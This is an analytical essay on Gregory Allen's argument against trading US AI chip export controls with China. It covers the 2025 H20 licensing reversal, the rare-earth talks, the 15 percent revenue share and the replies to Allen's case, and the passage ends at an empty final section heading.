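# Gregory Allen's Case Against Trading AI Chip Export Controls in US–China Deals

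## The chip controls and Allen's position before the 2025 trade talks

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them, for national security reasons. In 2025 the second Trump administration began to bargain over these restrictions in its trade talks with China, and it licensed the American company Nvidia to sell China the H20, an AI chip whose sale it had blocked three months earlier. Gregory C. Allen, then an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argued that the government should not trade such controls for commercial concessions. His case depends on how much computing power China can buy, how much it can make, and how far the controls limit either.

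Allen told a House committee that before joining CSIS he had spent three years at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he ended as director of strategy and policy. CSIS (2022) announced his appointment in April 2022, six months before the Biden administration issued its main chip controls. He explained those controls that October in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, and followed it in 2024 with *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The Wire China's *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry* (2023) ranked him among the most influential analysts in Washington on the subject. He directed CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center for most of 2025, but the title page of his December Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), lists him as its senior advisor. He announced his departure in April 2026 in a CSIS podcast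 episode, *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research, according to SEMICON Taiwan's speaker biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*.

### How the controls work

An export control is a government rule that forbids selling a listed item abroad or requires a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips and decides on licence applications. How BIS reviews applications matters as much as which items it lists. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default, and Allen pointed out in 2022 that a licence requirement on those terms is in practice a ban. An administration can therefore reopen a trade without changing the list, by granting the licences.

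Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) distinguishes controls on listed items, on named buyers (the "Entity List"), on particular uses, and on services by American firms and citizens. The foreign direct product rule also extends American law to goods that foreigners make with American technology. Almost every chip factory uses American machines, so the rule applies even to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips.

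Washington has separate controls on AI chips, which limit the compute (processing capacity for training and running AI models) that China can buy, and on chipmaking equipment, which limit the compute it can make. In September 2022, news broke that the government had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that the lost revenue would go to Chinese chip designers, giving them the customers they needed to catch up. Allen thought this was a sound criticism of the chip rules alone, but on 7 October the government also restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines. Allen wrote in his December 2024 CSIS report, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, that there is little point in refusing China the chips if it can buy the equipment to make them.

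The equipment rules have two tiers. BIS bars machines that are useful only for advanced chips from all of China. It bars a much larger group of machines, used on both old and new production lines, only from factories that make advanced chips. The second tier relies on buyers to be truthful about how they will use the machines and where they will keep them.

### From Huawei to the October 2023 rule

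The first controls date from Trump's first term. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Allen's March 2025 study, cites industry sources who told him that ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China in early 2020. Export controls have kept all of these machines out of China. The administration also put the Chinese electronics company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from manufacturing Huawei's designs. Huawei had planned to make an AI chip at TSMC that year, and Nvidia gained from the chip's absence.

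In October 2022, the Biden administration extended chip export controls from individual companies to all of China. Allen said it did so because attempts to stop only military buyers had failed. In 2015, the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its Xeon processors to a Chinese military university, but the university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them.

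The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds: 300 trillion operations per second of processing power and 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to make a new chip just for China. They did not know that Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses in its A100 to slow the interconnect without reducing processing power, and could legally sell the resulting chip, the A800, to China. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, needed only minor redesign. According to Allen's sources, officials understood the problem by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to fix it. In the meantime, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

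### The 2023 thresholds and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect limit and replaced it with two measures that are harder to engineer around. One is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Manufacturers already count them that way, so the score is the speed on the datasheet multiplied by the number of bits in each input. This puts speeds at different precisions on one scale, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies with precision, the highest score counts.

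The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. BIS added it so that a buyer could not match a forbidden chip by purchasing more of a smaller one. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, suggests a second purpose: density separates efficient new chips from old ones, which allowed officials to lower the TPP limit without catching obsolete products. For data-centre chips bound for China, the thresholds work like this:

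| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, which may refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, which may refuse |
| below these limits | below these limits | no licence under this rule |

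Nvidia designed the H20 for the bottom row. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. This gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros and so doubles its nominal speed. The rule counts speed without the shortcut, which is half that figure, or 1,979. Multiplying by the 8-bit length gives a score of 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and 6.7 times the H20's score.

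| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |

The densities come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), which describes the H20 as a cut-down H100. Dividing TPP by density gives a die area of about 816 square millimetres for both chips, which supports that description. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same processing power would have pushed the H20's density above 3.2 and into the notification tier.

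None of these thresholds covers memory, where the H20 beats the H100. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip. Reading it once takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 21 on the H100. The arithmetic for that token, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes the H20 about half a millisecond. So when a chip answers a single user, reading memory takes most of the time, and the H20 should be slightly faster. This advantage fades once a chip handles several dozen requests together, because it can then read the parameters once for many calculations. The H100 is far ahead in training, which is mostly heavy arithmetic.

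In December 2024, Allen cited a similar judgement from Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, who found the H20 poor value for training frontier models but not for running them, and wanted BIS to ban it. BIS had just restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but it exempted memory already fixed to a processor, so the H20 stayed legal. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024.

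### Allen's estimates in March 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Allen partly agreed in his March study. DeepSeek had said that it trained V3, released a month before R1, on H800s, which the 2022 rule had allowed. But Allen argued that chips still mattered, and quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Allen also pointed out that Nvidia had been able to sell every chip TSMC could make for it since 2022. While that shortage lasts, each chip sold to China is one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually an American one.

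Most of the study's new evidence concerned Huawei. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, on orders from shell companies acting on Huawei's behalf, and that Huawei now had all of them. Two of these dies make one Ascend 910C, which DeepSeek reportedly found to have 60 percent of an H100's performance when running models and to be unattractive for training them. Industry sources said about a quarter of the 910Cs failed during assembly, which would leave roughly 750,000 working chips.

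Huawei's domestic supplier, SMIC, was doing much worse. Allen estimated that a wafer holds about 80 of these dies, and a source told him that only 16 of them came out fully functional, a yield of 20 percent. SMIC produced 20,000 wafers a month on its "7-nanometre" process, which was several years behind TSMC's best. At that output and yield, it would have needed more than six months of making only these dies to match what Huawei had obtained from TSMC. The yield is uncertain, because the *Financial Times* had reported 40 percent, also from anonymous sources. Allen suspected that the newspaper's figure included chips that worked only at reduced performance.

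Allen expected output to rise in any case. Two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had legally bought American machines by promising to make only older chips, then resold them to SMIC without the required licence. SMIC aimed to use these machines to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it made only Ascend 910Cs, which he thought unlikely, that would be enough for 400,000 a month before assembly losses, even at a 20 percent yield.

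Allen concluded from this that American companies were still ahead in the race to human-level AI, but that it was "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two", however aggressive the controls. He made these estimates in early 2025, and many of the numbers behind them came from people he did not name. He thought such a short lead made the controls more important, because the government had already used up all its margin for sloppy implementation and large-scale smuggling. The news site *The Information* had counted at least eight smuggling networks that had each handled deals worth more than $100 million, while BIS had fewer than 600 staff to police American exports of every sensitive technology. Allen considered strict rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement the worst available policy, because they had nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and none of the strategic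 benefit.

The study dealt only with leaks, but Allen had briefly mentioned a possible bargain in his December 2024 report, after China opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. He wrote that some Americans might hope Washington would lift the AI chip controls if Beijing dropped the case. He called that "exceedingly unlikely" but did not argue against such a deal.

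## How the H20 was blocked and then licensed during the trade talks

At the start of April 2025, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence, although the Trump administration had spent months preparing to restrict it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. On 9 April, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House had put the restrictions on hold. Its two unnamed sources said the rules had been ready to take effect that week.

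The reprieve ended almost as soon as it became public. Nvidia disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April, that the government had told it on 9 April that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which counted under the October 2023 thresholds. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department also applied the requirement to AMD's MI308.

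The $5.5 billion was Nvidia's upper estimate of what it would lose on H20 stock and on components it had already agreed to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter.

### Rare earths, Geneva and London

By then the two countries were in a tariff war, with duties reaching 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones. In April, China also restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, fighter jets and missiles. It has a near monopoly on refining them, so American manufacturers had few other suppliers. In May, negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut the tariffs until 10 August.

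The truce soon faltered. American officials complained that China was approving rare-earth exports too slowly. Chinese officials objected to new BIS guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaching US export controls. In late May and early June, Washington responded by requiring licences for chip-design software, jet engine parts, nuclear materials and ethane, a component of natural gas used to make plastics.

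Officials told the companies that these curbs were for security reasons. The software firm Cadence, for instance, said the government had told it that its products posed an unacceptable risk of military use in China. But Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* described the curbs as a way to get rare earths. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came close to saying so on CNBC on 11 June, when he said that if China wanted to annoy the United States, Trump was "strong enough to annoy you back equally".

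Even on those terms, the ethane rule gave the United States little leverage. Philip Luck, an economist at CSIS, calculated in the center's *U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025) that China stood to lose at most 5 to 6 percent of its ethylene production capacity, while American producers were losing about $2 million a day in exports. Giving up that rule did not harm US security. That is harder to say of the restrictions on design software, because the October 2022 controls had already restricted some of it to slow Chinese chipmaking.

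Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. As the talks opened, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the United States would ease some chip controls in return for rare earths. He excluded the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", and Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) reports that he included the H20 in that category. Transport Topics also reported that Nvidia's high-end chips were not up for negotiation and that the United States would reverse only measures from the previous month.

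Chen, Potkin, Freifeld and colleagues (2025), in *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved*, also reported that the London talks had left the AI chip controls unchanged. Their two sources said China's negotiators had appeared to link those controls to the specialised magnets that American weapons makers need. China promised faster licences for civilian manufacturers but made no commitment on the military magnets, so it still held something the United States wanted.

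On 11 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). Asked whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips, he said it had done the opposite, citing the H20 restriction. By 3 July, the Commerce Department had told the design-software companies that they could sell to China again, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025).

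### Whether the H20 was part of the bargain

The research firm Rhodium Group dates Huang's White House meeting with Trump to 10 July. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. The next day, three senior officials linked the decision to the trade talks.

Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). He told CNBC that American negotiators had said to the Chinese during the magnets deal that H20 sales would resume (NTD, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*, 2025). Bessent said the H20 control had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025). When his interviewer asked again about a quid pro quo, Bessent called the decision "all part of a mosaic". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser,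 also said the decision was part of the overall trade negotiation.

China's Commerce Ministry gave a different account on 18 July. In the translation published in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), the ministry said that the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, doing so in early July, and had now "taken the initiative" to allow H20 sales. Export Compliance Daily's *China Calls on US to 'Continue' Reversing Export Controls After H20s* (2025) quotes a translation with the same phrase. The ministry then immediately asked the United States to lift more restrictions.

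A third explanation does not involve the trade talks. Fortune (2025), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Huang had lobbied for months, with help from Sacks and other allies in the White House. The *Times* also reported that Trump had made up his mind by the end of the hour-long meeting with Huang. If so, the chip was probably not a settled part of a deal reached a month earlier.

The evidence from June favours Beijing's version of what the two sides agreed in London. Hassett and Bessent both spoke before anyone had to defend the reversal, and news reports from the talks match what they said. Bessent's mention of Geneva is especially doubtful, since Transport Topics reported that export controls were not up for negotiation there. But the Chinese had asked about AI chips, and an American negotiator could have given them a private assurance in London or in the following weeks. That would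 fit Lutnick's account without making the H20 a formal term of the agreement.

Both governments also had reasons to slant their accounts. American officials were being criticized for the decision, which would look better if they had obtained rare earths in return. Beijing did not want to appear to have made concessions for a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened for the Chinese market. Neither side disclosed the full terms at the time, and the public statements cannot settle whether the chip decision was exchanged for rare earths.

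Feng and Allyn's sources said that officials had been planning the H20 control for months, which suggests that it began as a security measure and became a bargaining tool later. Its original purpose matters in a dispute over sworn testimony. On 12 June, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on a House committee, asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any new controls to gain leverage in the trade talks. Kessler answered that the bureau based new controls on national security and foreign policy. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that Lutnick and Bessent had since contradicted him. For the H20, the statements can be reconciled, because Kessler was describing why BIS imposes controls and Bessent was describing how negotiators had used one. Kessler's answer is much harder to reconcile with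 the ethane rule.

### Reactions in Washington

Bessent also argued that Huawei already made an equivalent chip, so a ban would only cost Nvidia sales. Five weeks earlier he had called the H20 "a very upper-end chip". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, disputed that Huawei's chip was equivalent in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July. According to the committee's statement, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, especially in memory. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks thought the administration had misled the public either in April, when it called the chip a danger, or in July, when it said China already had one as good.

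Other critics were more concerned about the precedent than the chip. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable, and had "finally succeeded". The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States had previously rejected Chinese attempts to bargain on such terms. At least one exception came in 2018, during Trump's first trade war, when he lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's request. The H20 requirement was broader than that ban because it covered a class of chips for the whole country rather than sales to one company.

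On 28 July, 20 former officials and policy researchers asked Lutnick to reverse the decision, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). The signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, David Feith, formerly of the National Security Council, and Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass. Pottinger's signature was more awkward for the administration than a separate letter from Senate Democrats led by Chuck Schumer, because he had helped make Trump's own China policy. Allen did not sign, but the signatories cited his October 2022 report to argue that China's army would use chips sold to civilian companies.

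The signatories said the H20 was better than the H100 at running trained models, which is true only when memory speed limits performance. Like Allen in March, they argued that chips for China come out of a limited supply, and they pointed to reported Chinese orders worth $16 billion. This is a good argument against making new H20s, but a weaker one against selling those Nvidia had already built, which couldn't be turned back into parts for a better chip. They also warned that Beijing would ask for more, as its Commerce Ministry had done ten days earlier.

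### The 15 percent revenue share

On 10 August, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for export licences, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA and AMD will pay 15% for the right to sell* (2025). Trump confirmed the arrangement the next day, calling it "a little deal" and the H20 "obsolete", in remarks quoted in *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China*.

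Bessent credited Trump with the idea and said the money could help pay down the national debt. In Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025), he called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries. He was also willing to negotiate over the H20 because it raised no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025). But the government had restricted the chip in April on national security grounds.

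Lawyers and former officials raised two objections to the payment. One is that the Constitution forbids the government to tax goods exported "from any State." The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cites a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court applied this clause to a charge on cargo leaving American ports. Congress had called the charge a user fee, but the court struck it down because it had the marks of a tax. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* gives a reply available to the government, which is that many of these chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan and shipped from there, so they may not count as exports "from any State." A second possible reply, that the payment depends on revenue and not on the quantity exported, is unlikely to persuade a court.

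The other objection concerns the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences. The Act forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, wherever the chips are made. An article in Lawfare argued in 2026 that a percentage of sales is plainly such a fee, and that only Congress may levy a tax, whatever the president calls it. The administration's best answer may be that nobody formally charged for the licences. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted a BIS official who said that the licences did not list the payment as a condition.

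That answer leaves unclear what would oblige Nvidia to pay. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government expected its 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). For the more powerful H200, the administration later collected its share as an import tariff instead.

### Beijing's response and the number of chips sold

Reuters reported in July that Chinese companies were scrambling to order the H20, and that ByteDance and Tencent were preparing applications, though ByteDance denied it. But on 31 July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", meaning that someone might track the chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, according to AP's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*.

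In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. *The Information* then reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop producing it. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the cyberspace regulator had gone further with another chip Nvidia had designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, telling ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering it.

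Chinese antitrust officials also objected to Nvidia selling China weakened products, which it could hardly have avoided while complying with US export controls. They preliminarily found, as summarised by Game Industry Library (2026), that these sales broke the conditions China had set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, which would have been odd if it had given up rare earths to get the chip. It may have wanted the concession as a first step towards better chips, but its behaviour fits more easily with its claim that Washington had acted alone.

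Very few H20s reached China under the new licences. Nvidia received the licences in August 2025 and made about $60 million in revenue under them, according to its annual report for the year to January 2026. Kress said in November that large orders never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to TrendForce.

Nvidia did not say how many chips the $60 million covered, but its earlier sales allow a rough estimate. Its revenue in China was $17 billion in the year to January 2025, and it reportedly shipped a million H20s there in 2024, so the average price was probably no more than about $17,000. The $60 million would cover about 3,500 chips at that price, or 6,000 at $10,000 each. The government's 15 percent share of the $60 million would be $9 million.

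## Allen's argument and the replies to it

Allen criticised the H20 decision on CSIS's AI Policy Podcast in early August 2025 and made a fuller case for the controls to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. He did not say outright that Washington should keep export controls out of trade talks in his written testimony or in the podcast remarks quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says*. His reasons imply that conclusion only if China will not offer anything worth more than the controls. Others have stated it directly, including Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

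Allen starts from the claim that computing power is the United States' largest single advantage over China in AI. Chinese AI companies say they lack chips, so selling them chips would ease their worst shortage. Nor would the sales make China dependent on American chips for long, he argues, because no American policy will persuade Beijing to give up its goal of self-sufficiency.

### How much the chips matter

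Allen told the senators that without the Biden administration's controls, China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. As evidence that China was short of chips, he quoted Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called the lack of graphics cards and computing resources "the most severe problem". He also cited DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who had said that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to complain about controls, but Chinese companies did rush to order the H20 in July, before Beijing discouraged them.

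Brookings, a Washington think tank, also found in a later analysis of the two countries' AI strategies that Chinese labs are short of compute, but it attributed the shortage to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The capital explanation is hard to reconcile with Liang's statement that money was never the problem, though he was speaking only for DeepSeek. If money is also short, lifting the controls would close only part of the compute gap.

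Allen connects this gap to military power. At the hearing he called it "simply nonsensical" to think that the United States could lose its lead in AI and keep its military lead, according to New Kerala's *US Sees India as Key AI Partner Amid Growing China Challenge*. But Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", because China's army will use AI whether or not Chinese companies can buy the H20. He thinks the controls are really about economic competition.

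Ball is probably right that controls can't keep a military from getting the chips it needs. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, who opposed the H20 sales, said that 2,700 H20s were enough for a supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025). Smugglers could supply that many. But Allen's claim is about the size of China's whole AI industry, which needs far more chips than one military supercomputer does. The disagreement matters for bargaining because, if the controls mainly protect an economic lead, a government could reasonably weigh them against other economic interests.

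Another objection is that chips are becoming less decisive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons: smuggling is widespread, developers increasingly improve models through better software, and countries now compete over how widely they use AI as well as over who trains the best model.

The software argument is weaker than it looks, because American companies can use better methods too. If a new technique halves the computing a model needs, a company with a million chips can still do ten times as much as one with 100,000. Efficiency will still let a Chinese lab reach any given level of capability sooner, so the controls can only delay this. Running models for millions of people also takes chips, and this is the work the H20 does best. Wang expected tighter controls to widen the gap in AI adoption.

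Smuggling makes the controls less valuable, but Chatham House recommends adding other controls, such as checks on who can use powerful AI systems through the cloud. It does not conclude that Washington should sell the chips, and it describes Washington's reversals as "the worst of both worlds".

### Whether sales keep China dependent

The day after Nvidia announced the H20 licences, Lutnick gave the administration's case for selling chips to China. In an interview summarised in Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025), he said the United States should sell China enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the chips and the software written for them. He added that China would get only the "fourth best" chips.

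Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the case more fully. A shortage of American chips gives Huawei a bigger market and China a stronger reason to invest. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, so if its AI chips come close to American ones, customers there may build entirely on Huawei. ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, adds in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* that sales to China pay for American research and deny Chinese chipmakers the scale they need to compete.

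Allen replies that these arguments assume China's strategy depends mainly on what the United States does. The United States never restricted exports of the machines that make solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. In electric cars, Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. By 2024, more than 95 percent of the parts in its Shanghai cars were made in China. Those suppliers now also sell to Tesla's Chinese competitors, which have hired away many of Tesla's early employees.

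Allen's example from the chip industry is YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. In 2019 it began removing American companies from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time. No significant export controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it acted because it feared future ones.

Allen says he cannot be certain that controls would have stopped China's rise in solar cells or electric cars, and that semiconductor controks have both helped and hindered Chinese firms. He also accepts that controls made Beijing and Chinese companies more eager to replace American technology, but says eagerness alone does not produce results. His cases refute the claim that China builds its own industries only when Washington cuts it off, but they are weaker evidence that controls slow it down. Allen cites a 2024 review by Bernstein Research to argue that technical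 complexity best predicts where China has fallen short. If so, controls explain less of the shortfall.

Events since the H20 decision support Allen's view of Beijing's intentions. In October 2025, three months after Washington agreed to license the chip, Xi called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors. In December, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion in new subsidies for the industry, according to testimony published by FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank. The *Financial Times*, as summarised by OODA Loop, reported that some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting and that the push away from foreign chips, which his strategy was meant to counter, intensified after it.

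ITIF concedes that the United States cannot keep China dependent forever. The dispute is therefore about whether, until China can make enough good chips of its own, sales hold back Huawei more than they help Chinese AI companies. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the H20 gave Beijing "a bridge" from its present shortage to self-reliance. This seems the more likely result, because Beijing can let its companies buy American chips while it subsidises Huawei, then stop the purchases when Huawei is ready.

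MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, starts from the same premise as Allen but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that Beijing would rather accept a temporary gap in chips for training AI than depend permanently on the United States, so export controls only help its push for self-sufficiency. But if Beijing has already decided to do without American chips, the controls can at most speed up that push. MacCarthy's point does expose a limit to Allen's case, because licences give China little computing power when Beijing tells companies not to use them, as happened with the H20.

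The argument about research money is easier to answer, because a lost Chinese sale costs Nvidia little while chips are in short supply. Allen had pointed out in March that Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said in remarks published by the law firm Covington (2026) that companies could find plenty of customers outside China, though he was defending his own policy.

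Allen went further on the podcast and argued that controls had protected Nvidia. Huawei launched an AI chip made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2019, a year before Nvidia sold a 7-nanometre one, and Beijing had ordered government agencies to stop using foreign technology within three years. The 2020 controls then cut Huawei off from TSMC. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, however, says that Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 had a slightly better chip, the Ascend 910B. But Huawei used shell companies to obtain dies for that same chip from TSMC, so its success owes much to poor enforcement and is doubtful evidence of self-sufficiency.

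### Equipment controls and the submarine comparison

Allen thinks the controls on advanced chipmaking equipment are the most important the United States has. He argues that if Washington cannot change China's goal, it should make the goal "as expensive and complicated as possible" to reach. He also argues that a country without the best machines will struggle to make the best chips however much it spends. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018. It never received one, and Allen told the senators that the company had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. He thinks that if the sale had gone through, Chinese chipmakers might now be level with the world's best.

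He also argues that these controls cost the toolmakers less than they claim. If China cannot buy advanced machines, chipmakers elsewhere will buy them to meet the same demand, while China buys more machines for older chips. He quotes ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, who said in 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on global demand for wafers and that the country where the wafers are made "doesn't matter".

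This is convincing for ASML, which has no competitor in EUV. But American toolmakers have foreign rivals and could lose sales even if world demand holds steady. Asia Society cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study, which found that export controls "impose significant costs on domestic firms" making the restricted technology. Still, some people who want to sell chips to China support equipment controls. ITIF would keep the restrictions on EUV machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". An opponent of the H20 ban can therefore agree with Allen that Washington should not trade away the equipment controls.

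Allen argues against the commercial case for selling by comparing it to letting China buy American nuclear submarines. The sales would bring in money for American research and, in theory, reduce China's need to build its own submarines. But China would not expect the sales to last, so it would copy the submarines as fast as it could and keep funding its own shipyards. In the meantime, it would have a more dangerous navy. Allen applies the comparison only to chipmaking equipment in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the version of his testimony on the CSIS website, but also applies it to AI chips in the version he submitted to the Senate.

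The comparison fits chipmaking equipment better than it fits chips. A chipmaker can take apart a foreign machine it owns, and Allen notes that toolmakers also train their customers to get the most out of the machines. A company can learn much less from a finished chip. Huawei could already design good AI chips in 2019, and its problem since then has been manufacturing, which it cannot learn by studying an H20.

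The buyers are different too. A navy can keep ordering inferior submarines as long as the state pays for them, but Alibaba and ByteDance compete for customers and want the best chips they can get. When they buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses sales, so the dependence argument is stronger for chips than for submarines. It is still weaker than Lutnick supposed, because Beijing can overrule the companies.

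Like submarines, AI chips are useful the day they arrive, whereas chipmaking machines go into a factory that takes years to build. So the case against selling the chips rests mainly on the computing power they provide, and it weakens if the chips are few or poor. The case against selling the machines depends much less on the size of any one sale.

### Trading chips for rare earths

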